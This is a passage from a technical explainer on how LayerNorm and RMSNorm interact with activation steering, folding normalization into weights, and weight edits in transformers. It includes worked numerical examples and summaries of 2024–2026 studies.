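| 0.001 | 91% | 77% |

With d = 4,096, the third row corresponds to a stream of length 0.64. Its mean square is 0.0001, and ε raises the divisor from √0.0001 to √0.00011, so the output reaches 95.3% of its full length. Doubling the vector raises this to 98.8%. With a smaller ε of 0.000001, the same percentages apply to entries about 3.2 times smaller.

ε rarely matters in a model's middle layers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) reports typical activation lengths of 15 to 25 in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, where d is 1,024. The entries of x then have a root mean square of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so less than 0.005% of a push along x remains after normalization.

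A small stream is also unusually sensitive to pushes in every other direction, because the Jacobian divides by the stream's size. The factor 1/√(σ² + ε) is about 95 when entries are around 0.01, compared with about 1 when they are around 1. The default ε caps this factor at 316. Because ε makes a difference only when the stream is so small that a steering vector of ordinary length would overwhelm it anyway, ε is unlikely to be the reason an early-layer edit fails.

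Individual tokens can be exceptions at any depth. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) notes that the first token has an unusually small root mean square before normalization at certain layers of OLMo 2. Its training method uses these derivatives and caps the factor to stop such tokens from dominating. The first token is worth checking separately if an analysis relies on exact scale invariance.

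### Why rescaling the stream at one layer is not inert

Although normalization is scale-invariant, multiplying the residual stream of a Pre-LN model by a constant leaves the output unchanged only if it happens after the last sublayer, when just the final normalization and the unembedding remain.

If we rescale the stream at any earlier point, the next sublayer writes the same vector as before, but into a stream of a different length, as the four-number example in the first section showed. If the stream has length 100 and the sublayer writes a vector of length 10, the ratio of the write to the stream is 10%. If we first multiply the stream by ten, the ratio falls to 1%, and the write has little effect on the input to the following sublayer.

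The full effect is easy to state. Suppose we multiply every token's stream by c after some layer, and the next sublayer adds u:

c·x + u = c·(x + u/c)

Normalization removes the c in front, so the next sublayer receives the same input as if the stream had stayed at x and the write had been u/c. The same applies to each later sublayer, so apart from ε, multiplying the stream by c at one layer is equivalent to dividing everything that later sublayers write by c instead.

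As the scale factor c grows, the later sublayers have less influence on the final direction, until the unembedding in effect reads the stream from the layer where it was scaled. As c shrinks towards zero, the later sublayers' outputs dominate instead. If the stream has length 100 and the remaining sublayers together add a vector of length 300 at right angles to it, the earlier content has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the final stream. Scaling the stream tenfold would raise this to 0.96 if the later sublayers still wrote the same total, but their outputs change because all but the first receive different normalized inputs. Scaling the embeddings and all the weights that write to the stream by the same factor avoids this, because the earlier and later content then grow equally.

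Steering also changes the length of the stream. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 100 to a stream of length 100 increases the stream's length to 141, so a later write of length 10 falls from 10% of the stream's length to 7%. With a steering vector of length 1,000, it falls to 1%. Strong steering therefore weakens later layers' contributions, even on topics unrelated to v.

The steering vector also loses influence as the stream grows with depth. If the stream doubles in length between the steered layer and the unembedding, a vector added at 10% of the stream's length ends up at about 5%, unless later sublayers amplify or cancel it. The angle calculated at the steered layer is exact for the next sublayer, but it can change later in the model.

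### Experiments that separate direction from length

Three studies from 2026 tested how much a model's behaviour depends on the stream's direction and how much on its length. All three found that direction matters more, but that changing the length also has an effect.

In Pythia-410M, Vardhan and Teja moved each token's stream by a fixed distance at every layer from 8 to 15, either by turning it in a random direction without changing its length or by changing its length without turning it. They recorded how much this raised the loss, the usual measure of next-token prediction error, from a baseline of 4.1. For a stream of length 20, a distance of 1 means a turn of 2.9° or a 5% change in length.

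| Distance moved | Rise in loss from rescaling | Rise in loss from turning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| 20 | 5.43 | 7.75 |

At the smallest distance, turning did 43 times as much damage as rescaling. But rescaling by a distance of 5 still caused a rise of 0.70, which is large for an edit that the next LayerNorm removes. Pythia has a LayerNorm before every sublayer, so this damage must have come from the changed balance between the stream and later writes. The last row is harder to interpret because shortening a vector by 20 reverses it if its length is below 20, and many of these vectors were that short.

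In the same paper, however, rescaling did more damage than turning on a test of whether the model prefers verbs that agree with their subjects. Rescaling by a distance of 5 cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, whereas turning cut it only to 87.9%. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length adjusts the fine processing of syntax. The test used only 200 sentence pairs, and they report different patterns in models with RMSNorm, so this may be weak evidence about current models. Still, it shows that the edit with the smaller effect on average loss can do more damage to a specific ability.

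*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. About an eighth of the way through each model, Guda edited the residual stream, except for a small set of directions close to the model's next-token prediction. One edit scrambled the direction of the remainder while roughly keeping its length, and the other halved its length. The KL divergence between the original and edited next-token distributions was 2.846 nats after scrambling and 0.047 after halving. Generated outputs were identical to the originals 6.1% of the time after scrambling, compared with 38.8% after halving.

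The sixtyfold gap overstates the difference between direction and length, because the two edits were not the same size. Giving a vector a random new direction moves it by about 1.4 times its length, while halving it moves it by half its length. Halving also left the protected directions at full size, so it changed the stream's direction a little. Even so, this edit, which mostly changed length, altered about 61% of the outputs.

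Aparin and Gaintseva came closest to isolating the effect of length in a steering experiment. They first trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Scaling every activation to length 1 barely changed the probes' accuracy. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% on the raw activations and 92.4% on the scaled ones. A probe given only the length scored 53.4%, close to chance.

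They then steered each token to a chosen cosine with the steering vector and multiplied the result by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2, which leaves its direction unchanged. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, as a multiple of its value without steering.

| Target cosine | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
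| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Within each row, the next sublayer receives the same input in all four columns. When steering is gentle, the stream's length hardly matters. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the stream by 20% nearly halves the perplexity, but perplexity is still 83.5 times its normal value, so the model remains badly damaged. The steered trait varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths.

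Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity to represent other information alongside the steered concept. This doesn't fit well with scale invariance, because normalization removes the extra length before any sublayer can use it. A simpler explanation is that a sharply turned stream is unlike what the later sublayers were trained on, so they add disruptive vectors to it, which a longer stream dilutes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but the dilution follows from the equation in the previous subsection.

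Some methods restore the stream's original length after adding v. In the same study, ordinary steering with a fixed α gave nearly the same results with and without this step. Restoring the length is reasonable, but it doesn't make steering safe, and at large angles it can make the damage worse.

### What happens at very large α

Taimeskhanov and colleagues, whose limit for large α came up in the previous section, give both the limiting logits and a short proof. If h is the stream at the steered layer, the final stream is

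h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that later sublayers write. Each of these sublayers reads a normalized input, which has a bounded length however large α is, so R(α) is bounded too. The term αv keeps growing and eventually dominates. With W for the unembedding matrix, the logits therefore approach

LN(v)Wᵀ as α → +∞, and LN(−v)Wᵀ as α → −∞

where LN stands for whichever normalization the model uses. Neither limit contains h, which is why the prompt drops out. Besides a nonzero v (or Pv, for LayerNorm), the argument needs a normalization before every sublayer, as in a Pre-LN model.

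The proof implies that the cross-entropy loss should stop rising once the output distribution stops changing. Without normalization, the logits would keep growing in proportion to α, and the loss would normally grow with them.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this on eleven models: a one-layer GPT they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and flattery. Each vector was the difference between average activations on 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that didn't, and they added it at every position of the prompt. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose in a U shape around α = 0, then levelled off for large positive and negative α.

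The limiting output is useless as text, but its most likely tokens are often related to the steered concept. At α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics, and "sadness" and "despair" for depression. We expect this from the formula when v points towards the unembedding vectors of related words. Vectors from early layers produced related words less often. The limit still holds for them, but a direction that represents a concept in an early layer may not align with the unembedding vectors of words for that concept.

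Between zero and the plateau, the probability of most concept-related tokens rose to a peak and then fell, while the probability of a few kept rising. Another language model judged whether each generated text expressed the concept, and the share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, punctuation became the most likely token over a range of α and the concept faded from the output. In another, steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a false early rise in the share because the judge classified words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise prompt for the judge removed most of this rise.

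The α at which these effects appear depends on the length of v. When the experimenters scaled the steering vectors to length 1, they raised the maximum α from 200 to 2,000. A report that steering "failed at α = 50" can't be interpreted without the lengths of v and the stream. Given both lengths, the angle formula shows whether α = 50 rotated the stream slightly or enough to erase the prompt.

To choose α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest value before the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. One can then search below that value for the α that gives the strongest expression of the concept with an acceptable rise in cross-entropy. The best value differed between prompts, so an α chosen on a handful of them may be too weak or too strong on others.

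## Folding normalization into the weights to see what later layers can read

The angle formula shows how far a steering vector turns a sublayer's input, but not how strongly the sublayer responds. That depends on the reading matrix, which can amplify one direction and nearly erase another. The matrix in the model file doesn't show this directly, because the normalization layer subtracts the mean and applies its gain γ before the matrix acts. Folding merges those operations into the weights without changing what the model computes. We can then multiply the folded matrix by a steering vector to see what the sublayer receives.

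### Four steps for LayerNorm

The division by the standard deviation is LayerNorm's only nonlinear operation, so we can merge the mean subtraction, γ and β into the weights on either side. Let W be a reading matrix with one column per stream coordinate, b its bias, and n the vector after the mean subtraction and the division. The sublayer starts by computing

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b

Folding then takes four steps.

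1. Multiply W by diag(γ), the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each column of W is now larger or smaller by that coordinate's gain, and W·diag(γ)·n equals W(γ ⊙ n).
2. Replace b with b + Wβ, using the original W and not the matrix from step 1. β is the same for every token, so Wβ is a constant.
3. Subtract from each row of W·diag(γ) the mean of that row's entries. The result is M = W·diag(γ)·P. The entries of n sum to zero, so a constant added to a whole row contributes nothing to the row's product with n.
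4. Centre everything that writes to the stream: the token embeddings, any position embeddings, and the output matrices and biases of attention and the MLPs. For an output matrix, this means subtracting from each column its own mean. It removes the all-ones part of every write, which no LayerNorm would have passed on.

The stream x now has mean zero for every token, and the sublayer computes

M·x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε) + b + Wβ

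Division by the stream's length is all that remains of the LayerNorm.

The first three steps apply to the query, key and value matrices, the MLP's input matrix or matrices, and the unembedding, each with the gain and bias of the LayerNorm just before it. Some models have no bias b to add Wβ to. For GPT-Neo, TransformerLens first creates a bias of zeros. If a model uses one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, that matrix needs copying before folding, because its two roles require different changes.

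Step 4 has to cover every component that writes to the residual stream. Jiang and colleagues show that the stream's mean stays at zero only if the initial embedding and every sublayer's output have mean zero. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, breaks this condition, so anyone who fine-tunes a folded model with dropout after the output matrices has to centre those outputs again.

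### A worked example

In this example, a reading matrix with two rows follows a LayerNorm with gain γ = (2, 1, 0.5, 0) and bias β = (0, 1, 0, −1).

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row of W in the model file | (1, 3, 2, 5) | (2, −1, 2, 1) |
| After multiplying by γ | (2, 3, 1, 0) | (4, −1, 1, 0) |
| After centring | (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5) | (3, −2, 0, −1) |
| Bias before folding | 1 | 2 |
| Bias after folding | −1 | 0 |

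For the stream vector x = (3, 1, −1, 1) from earlier sections, the normalized vector n is (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). The original LayerNorm returns (2.83, 1, −0.71, −1), which the original matrix and bias turn into (0.41, 4.24). The folded matrix and bias give the same result directly from n.

The folded matrix maps the steering vector v = (4, 2, 2, 4) to (−2, 4), so v pushes the first output down and the second up. Multiplying v by W instead gives (34, 14), which suggests a strong upward push on both outputs. Most of the 34 comes from the all-ones part of v and from the fourth coordinate, whose gain is zero.

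Folding also shows which coordinates have little effect on a layer. A gain near zero makes a whole column of W·diag(γ) small, even when the entries of W are large. But each normalization layer has its own gain, so a coordinate that barely affects one sublayer may strongly affect the next.

The last column of the folded matrix contains −1.5 and −1, even though the gain there is zero, because raising the fourth entry of x raises the mean. LayerNorm then subtracts more from the other three entries, which the sublayer does read. This side effect is large with only four coordinates. A row of several thousand entries of mixed sign usually has a tiny mean, so a coordinate with almost no gain has almost no effect through this route.

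### Folding RMSNorm

RMSNorm needs only the first step. It usually has no β, and centring would change the model because RMSNorm's output doesn't generally sum to zero. In the example, the row (2, 3, 1, 0) applied to the RMSNorm of x gives 4.62, while the centred row gives 1.15. According to TransformerLens, its LayerNorm folding function also works for RMSNorm if the user turns off both bias folding and centring. For Gemma 2, the factor to fold is 1 plus the stored number.

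The gain of an output normalization, as in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, can't be folded into a neighboring matrix. No reading matrix comes directly after it, and moving it back into the output matrix would change the length that the normalization divides by.

### A LayerNorm model as an RMSNorm model with one dimension fewer

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used the same conversion as Jiang and colleagues for the first stage of a method for shrinking models. They also proved that once the gains are in the reading weights, we can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's output. For a rotation matrix Q, we multiply every writing weight by Q and every reading weight by its inverse. The RMSNorm between them doesn't affect the result, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The proof would fail if the gains were still in RMSNorm, because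 γ multiplies particular coordinates and a rotation mixes them.

Together, the two results make a LayerNorm model exactly equivalent to an RMSNorm model in d − 1 dimensions. We rotate the space so that the all-ones direction becomes the last coordinate. After centring, that coordinate is zero for every token, so we can delete it. The new RMSNorm averages the squares of d − 1 entries instead of d, so we multiply the reading weights by √(d/(d − 1)) and ε by d/(d − 1) to compensate.

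Jiang and colleagues drop a coordinate without rotating first. Their method is also exact, but it requires a modified RMSNorm that restores the missing entry before computing the length.

Ashkboos and colleagues then delete many more directions, choosing those in which a model's activations are smallest. In Llama-2 70B, they removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the model's performance on a set of standard tasks. Unlike the rotation, deleting directions is an approximation, and it works better the less those directions matter.

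### Checking which LayerNorms can fold

These steps assume a plain layout that not every network has. Guo and colleagues give an algorithm that follows the data through any network once and marks each intermediate result as centred or not centred.

- The output of a linear layer counts as centred, because centring the layer's weights will make it so.
- Multiplying by a single number preserves the mark.
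- A sum counts as centred only if everything in it does.
- Operations such as ReLU, softmax and joining vectors end to end remove the mark.

If a LayerNorm's input is marked, RMSNorm can replace that LayerNorm, and the algorithm lists the earlier layers whose weights need centring.

Under these rules, none of GPT-2's 25 LayerNorms can fold, because the algorithm doesn't count the embedding as a linear layer and the embedding is part of every later sum. Once Guo and colleagues centre the embedding's output, all 25 can fold. The same happened with OPT and Phi. In VMamba, an image model with a different architecture, centring raised the count only from 0 to 36 of 51. GPT-2's zero therefore comes mostly from how the algorithm classifies the embedding. Centring the embedding tables in advance, as in step 4, fixes this without adding computation at run time.

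Even if a LayerNorm passes this check, the conversion can break other parts of the model. Centring a layer's weights changes its output for every component that receives it, including those that receive it without a LayerNorm. Guo and colleagues therefore add a stricter criterion that the centred outputs go only to LayerNorms. Common transformers meet this criterion, but a model with an extra connection from the raw stream may not.

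Guo and colleagues also omit γ and β from their analysis for simplicity. This is harmless in a Pre-LN model, where a LayerNorm's output goes only to reading matrices. In a Post-LN model such as BERT, the output returns to the main path, and a learned gain and bias can give it a nonzero mean. They report identical outputs for BERT, but anyone converting another Post-LN model should compare its outputs with the original's.

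### Scoring a steering vector

With the folded matrices, we can estimate how strongly the rest of a model reads a steering vector. For each reading matrix after the point of steering, compute Mv and compare its length with what a random vector would give. For random centred vectors of length 1, the average squared length of the result is the sum of the squared entries of M, divided by d − 1. This gives

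score = (‖Mv‖ / ‖Pv‖) / √(sum of squared entries of M / (d − 1))

A score of 1 means the matrix responds to v about as strongly as to a random direction. In the example, Mv = (−2, 4) has length 4.47 and Pv has length 2, so the ratio is 2.24. The squared entries of M sum to 19, so a random vector would give a ratio of about 2.52, and v scores 0.89. For RMSNorm, v replaces Pv and d replaces d − 1. Computing Mv for a thousand random vectors also shows how much the result varies by chance.

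Adding the same number to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities, so we should subtract each column's mean over the vocabulary from the folded unembedding before multiplying it by v. The largest entries of the product then show which tokens v favours directly.

A direction can fairly easily score higher than random vectors. A model's activations are concentrated in certain directions, and later layers probably read many of those more strongly than average. The difference between activations on two unrelated sets of prompts may therefore also score well above 1, which makes it a useful second control. The score also doesn't measure the strength of the steering, since the sublayer receives α·Mv multiplied by √d and divided by the length of the steered stream. A direction with a score of 3 still has little effect if αv is a thousandth of the stream's length.

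A high score doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. In GPT-2, a vector that shifts all the keys of an attention head by the same amount leaves its attention pattern unchanged, because it adds the same number to all of each query's attention scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. Later layers can also cancel an earlier layer's effect. The score measures only direct reading, so it is better for finding layers to test than for predicting behaviour.

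A vector with a score of zero can still change the sublayer's result. The folded matrix in the example maps z = (2, 1, −7, 4), which has mean zero, to zero, but adding z to x changes the result from (0.41, 4.24) to (−0.63, 1.12). The products with M stay the same, but z raises the standard deviation from 1.41 to 5.34, and LayerNorm divides everything except the bias by it. Adding a vector that the sublayer doesn't read therefore weakens the effect of everything else in the stream.

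Exact zeros should be rare. An MLP's input matrix often has about four times as many rows as the residual stream has coordinates, and the unembedding has one row for every token in the vocabulary. With that many rows, a trained matrix will normally produce at least a small nonzero output for every centred direction.

### Claims of a very large null space

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Mahendran Kurapath use a first-order argument to claim that most directions in the stream lie in the null space of the logits' Jacobian, the set of directions that this matrix maps to zero. They conclude that an experimenter who sees only the outputs can't tell which steering vector is the "real" one.

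The proof is sound, but it requires only that the null space contain at least one direction. The claim that the null space is large is based on a separate estimate that doesn't use the Jacobian. Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts, computed their covariance matrix, and counted the singular values above 0.01. At three depths, they found 57 to 63 such values in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, and they treated the remaining directions as inert. They report that about 94% of directions are inert in Llama and 86% to 88% in Qwen. With stream sizes of 4,096 and 2,048, their formula would give about 98% for Llama and 93% to 94% for Qwen.

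The covariance shows the directions in which activations vary on those prompts, but not which directions later layers read. If each prompt supplied one vector, the count could not have exceeded 199 in any model, so at least 95% of Llama's directions would have looked inert regardless of the later weights. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify whether the two null spaces coincide.

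There is evidence that some directions with small activations matter to later layers. In *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) shrink models much as Ashkboos and colleagues do, but when choosing which directions to delete, they also estimate how sensitive the output is to each. When they compressed Llama-3.2-3B by 30%, perplexity was 30.1 with this method and 57.2 when directions were chosen by activation size alone. The uncompressed model's perplexity was 11.8.

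Venkatesh and Kurapath's behavioural experiments are more persuasive, though they support a narrower conclusion. They steered both models on five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added random unit vectors at right angles to v and scored the generated text with classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the difference averaged 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of v, since adding a perpendicular unit vector to a steering vector of length 10 turns it by only 5.7°. In a further test with different kinds of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

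For sentiment in Llama, vectors from two extraction methods had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar classifier scores. This might mean that very different vectors steer equally well, or that neither vector moved the classifier much.

In their most direct test, they separately added vectors v and v⊥ of equal length and measured how far each moved the next-token logits.

| Trait | Qwen: adding v | Qwen: then adding v⊥ | Llama: adding v | Llama: then adding v⊥ |
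|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, a random direction moved the logits about as far as the steering vector did. If nearly all directions were in the null space, the second number in each pair would be close to zero.

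Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding v⊥ to v changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector of equal length. But the replacement moves the stream by about 1.41 times the length of v, while adding v⊥ moves it by only the length of v. The ratio of the logit changes would therefore be about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. Qwen's ratios are close to this value, from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so something besides the size of the edit contributes there.

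The experiments support the view that a trait score can't identify a unique steering vector, but they don't show that the extra directions leave the output unchanged. Text can change in many ways without becoming more or less formal, and a formality classifier will miss those changes.

Even a correctly computed null space would give a weaker guarantee than LayerNorm's mean subtraction, whose invariance holds at any strength and on any prompt. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so a vector that is safe to add everywhere has to lie in the null space for every prompt. The Jacobian also describes only very small edits. Suppose the next sublayer doesn't read v, and v is at right angles to a residual stream vector of length 100. The Jacobian of that sublayer's input, after multiplication by M, gives exactly zero for v. But adding v at length 10 shrinks everything else the sublayer reads by 0.5%,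 and at length 100 by 29%.

### When tools use different versions of the same model

Folding changes a model's weights but not its behaviour, so two researchers can study the same model with different weights. TransformerLens is the most likely source of such mismatches. Its older loader, HookedTransformer, folded the normalization layers and centred the weights by default. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, which keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing. Switching to the new loader without changing anything else therefore produces a different residual stream in a LayerNorm model. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing, as the TransformerLens migration guide explains.

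Whether a steering vector survives such a change depends on which operation produced the new weights.

| Operation | Stream afterwards | Matching steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Fold γ and β into the reading weights | x | v |
| Centre the writing weights (LayerNorm models) | Px | Pv |
| Then rotate all weights by Q | QPx | QPv |
| Centre, then drop the last coordinate | first d − 1 entries of Px | first d − 1 entries of Pv |

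Folding γ doesn't change the stream, so no correction is needed. Centring removes the stream's all-ones component. An uncentred vector still works in TransformerLens, but measurements made on the raw stream may differ between the two versions. Rotation is far more serious because, in a model with d = 4,096, a vector from the original model typically has a cosine similarity of around 0.016 with its correct counterpart in a randomly rotated one. It is in effect a random vector, so steering with it will probably fail whatever the concept.

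The first row applies to vectors taken from the residual stream. Folding changes a vector taken from the output of a normalization layer, because that output is γ ⊙ n + β before folding and n afterwards. If we took the difference between two averages there before folding, we have to divide it by γ, entry by entry.

Probabilities are better than logits for checking that the folded model matches the original. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes folding as mathematically equivalent but cautions that the processed model's logits won't match the original's. Both statements are correct because the default processing also centres the unembedding over the vocabulary, which subtracts the same number from every logit at a given position. The probabilities should still agree up to rounding. The same documentation warns against running the processing twice on one model.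 The processing overwrites the weights, and the only way to recover the originals is to load the model again.

It also lists an exception for models such as OLMo 2 and BERT, which place normalization elsewhere. The library's names for the inputs to attention and the MLP usually refer to the stream before normalization, but in these models they refer to the stream after attention. A steering script can therefore run without errors on OLMo 2 but add its vector in a different place than it would in most models.

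Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router matrix chooses a few of many MLPs for each token. The router reads the normalized stream, so folding has to include it. A small rounding difference can make the router choose a different MLP, which changes the result far more than rounding normally would. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for Mixtral in half precision, and suggests skipping weight processing to reduce them. It is safer to run the steering experiment on the original weights and use a separate folded copy only to calculate scores.

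## Checking whether a weight edit can change anything

Normalization can cancel a weight edit in more ways than it can cancel a steering vector. An edited matrix may come before or after a normalization layer, and some models have one on each side. The table gives the result for the most common edits, ignoring ε.

| Edit | Can it change the model's output? |
|---|---|
| Add one repeated number to a column of a sublayer's output matrix | Not under LayerNorm. Under RMSNorm, yes |
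| Multiply everything that writes to the stream by one positive constant | No |
| Multiply a single output matrix by a positive constant | Yes, unless the model normalizes that sublayer's output |
| Add a multiple of 1/γ to a row of a reading matrix | Under LayerNorm, only by a constant that a bias can absorb. Under RMSNorm, yes |
| Multiply the query or key matrix by a positive constant | Yes, unless the model normalizes queries and keys |
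| Delete direction r from an output matrix | Yes, but if the model normalizes that output, part of r usually survives |

### Writing weights and the all-ones direction

A sublayer with output matrix A adds Az to the stream, where z is the vector A multiplies. Changing A by ΔA adds a further ΔA·z. If each column of ΔA is a single number repeated, ΔA·z lies along the all-ones direction for every z. In a Pre-LN model with LayerNorm throughout, such an edit, however large, changes no logit. For any other ΔA, subtracting each column's mean from that column leaves the part that can change the logits.

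Methods that edit facts often use a rank-one change, ΔA = ukᵀ, where k determines which inputs trigger the edit and u is the vector it writes. For an input z, kᵀz is a single number, so the edit adds a multiple of u to the stream and has the same inert share as u would as a steering vector. That share is usually tiny, so this loss should rarely matter for edits computed by an algorithm.

The rule also covers output biases and embeddings, except in models like GPT-2 that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Adding 5 to every entry of a token's row in that matrix doesn't change how the model processes the token in a prompt. But it shifts the token's logit by five times the sum of the final LayerNorm's outputs, which changes how likely the model is to predict that token.

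The usual way to delete a direction r is to replace A with A − r̂r̂ᵀA, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, so that the sublayer writes nothing along r. But LayerNorm centres the stream before each sublayer uses it, and a vector perpendicular to r can point almost the same way as r after centring. For example, (1, −1, −1, 0) is perpendicular to r = (4, 2, 2, 4), but their centred versions have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Centring r before the deletion solves this.

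### Scaling every writing weight, or only one

Suppose we multiply the token embeddings, any position embeddings, and every output matrix and output bias by the same positive constant c. The stream starts at c times its old value. If the first sublayer's normalization removes the c, the sublayer computes the same z as before and writes c times its old output. The stream is still c times the original, and the same reasoning applies to each later sublayer, up to the final normalization.

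With ε included, RMSNorm of the enlarged stream is

γ ⊙ cx / √(c²·(mean square of x) + ε′)

which equals the original exactly when ε′ = c²ε. LayerNorm works the same way, with the variance in place of the mean square. Leaving ε alone matters only when c is small. If the stream's entries have a root mean square of 0.5 and we divide all the writing weights by 100, a LayerNorm with PyTorch's default ε returns only about 85% of the original length.

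The reading weights and the normalization layers' gains and biases stay unchanged. As with folding, a matrix used for both embedding and unembedding needs to be copied first.

Scaling a single output matrix changes what a Pre-LN model computes. If a sublayer writes a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 100, doubling its output matrix and bias nearly doubles the angle by which it turns the stream, from 5.7° to 11.3°. Multiplying the matrix and bias by 100 makes the write ten times as long as the rest of the stream, so little of the earlier content remains in the next sublayer's input.

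Repeated fact editing can cause such growth by accident. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) studies "locate-and-edit" methods, which find a layer involved in recalling a fact and change its weights. The edited matrix grew roughly exponentially as edits accumulated, because a larger matrix produced larger updates. After 500 edits, the target layer's representations on unrelated factual prompts had shifted and spread out much more than after 100. Pre-LN normalization doesn't cancel this growth, because the rest of the residual stream doesn't grow with it.

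### Rotations and relabelled coordinates

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) combines the global scaling with the rotation from the previous section. The rotation requires folding γ into the reading weights first. The model still computes the same function, although almost all of its stored weights have changed.

The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, and later Li and Shen, used this freedom to average the weights of separately trained models. Averaging the weights directly normally ruins performance. After choosing a rotation and reorderings of the attention heads and MLP units, Theus and colleagues could interpolate linearly between two GPT-2 models with little or no rise in loss. Li and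 Shen transformed both models instead of one, and found almost no rise for language models with 160 million parameters and a small rise for models with billions. Much of the distance between these models' weights came from their different coordinates.

Fewer changes are inert if the gains stay in the normalization layers. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that an RMSNorm model then allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping the signs of any of them, provided no two coordinates share the same gain in every normalization layer. LayerNorm also allows reordering, but it allows only flipping all the signs together, because flipping just some of them changes the mean.

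In Sweeney's numerical tests, allowed relabellings changed the logits of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error, while independent sign flips in GPT-2 changed its logits by 105.8. The signs also matter when moving an edit to a relabelled copy of a model. With a small trained weight update, Qwen2.5-1.5B classified sentiment with 94.5% accuracy. When Sweeney moved the update to a relabelled copy, accuracy was 94.4% with the correct order and signs, but 52.3%, about chance, with the correct order alone.

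These results concern exact copies. Among models fine-tuned from the same base, Sweeney found that 96.2% to 100% of coordinates kept their positions, so edits can usually be moved between these models unchanged. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 come from separate training runs, and no relabelling of the whole stream passed a held-out test between them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, recommends fitting a rotation to the two models' activations and applying it to a steering vector before reusing the vector in the other model. This can only be approximate for separately trained models, because they don't compute the same function.

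### Reading weights under LayerNorm

Let w be one row of a reading matrix that follows a LayerNorm, and n the vector after mean subtraction and division. Adding c/γ to the row, with 1/γ taken entry by entry, gives

(w + c/γ)·(γ ⊙ n + β) = w·(γ ⊙ n + β) + c·Σnᵢ + c·Σβᵢ/γᵢ

= w·(γ ⊙ n + β) + c·Σβᵢ/γᵢ

The middle term is zero because the entries of n sum to zero. What remains is the same for every token, so subtracting it from the matrix's bias undoes the edit completely. w is a column in code that stores the matrix transposed.

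For example, take γ = (2, 1, 0.5, 1), β = (0, 1, 0, 0) and the row w = (1, 3, 2, 5). Adding 10/γ = (5, 10, 20, 10) to w gives (6, 13, 22, 15), which is almost five times as long. For our usual x = (3, 1, −1, 1), the row's output rises from 4.41 to 14.41. It rises by exactly 10 for every other stream vector too, so lowering the bias by 10 restores the original output.

Without that correction, the effect depends on which matrix changed. A constant added to every key in GPT-2 doesn't affect attention, as the previous section explained. Changing the unembedding can add a constant to one token's logit, which makes the model more or less likely to predict that token at every position. If β is zero, the constant is also zero.

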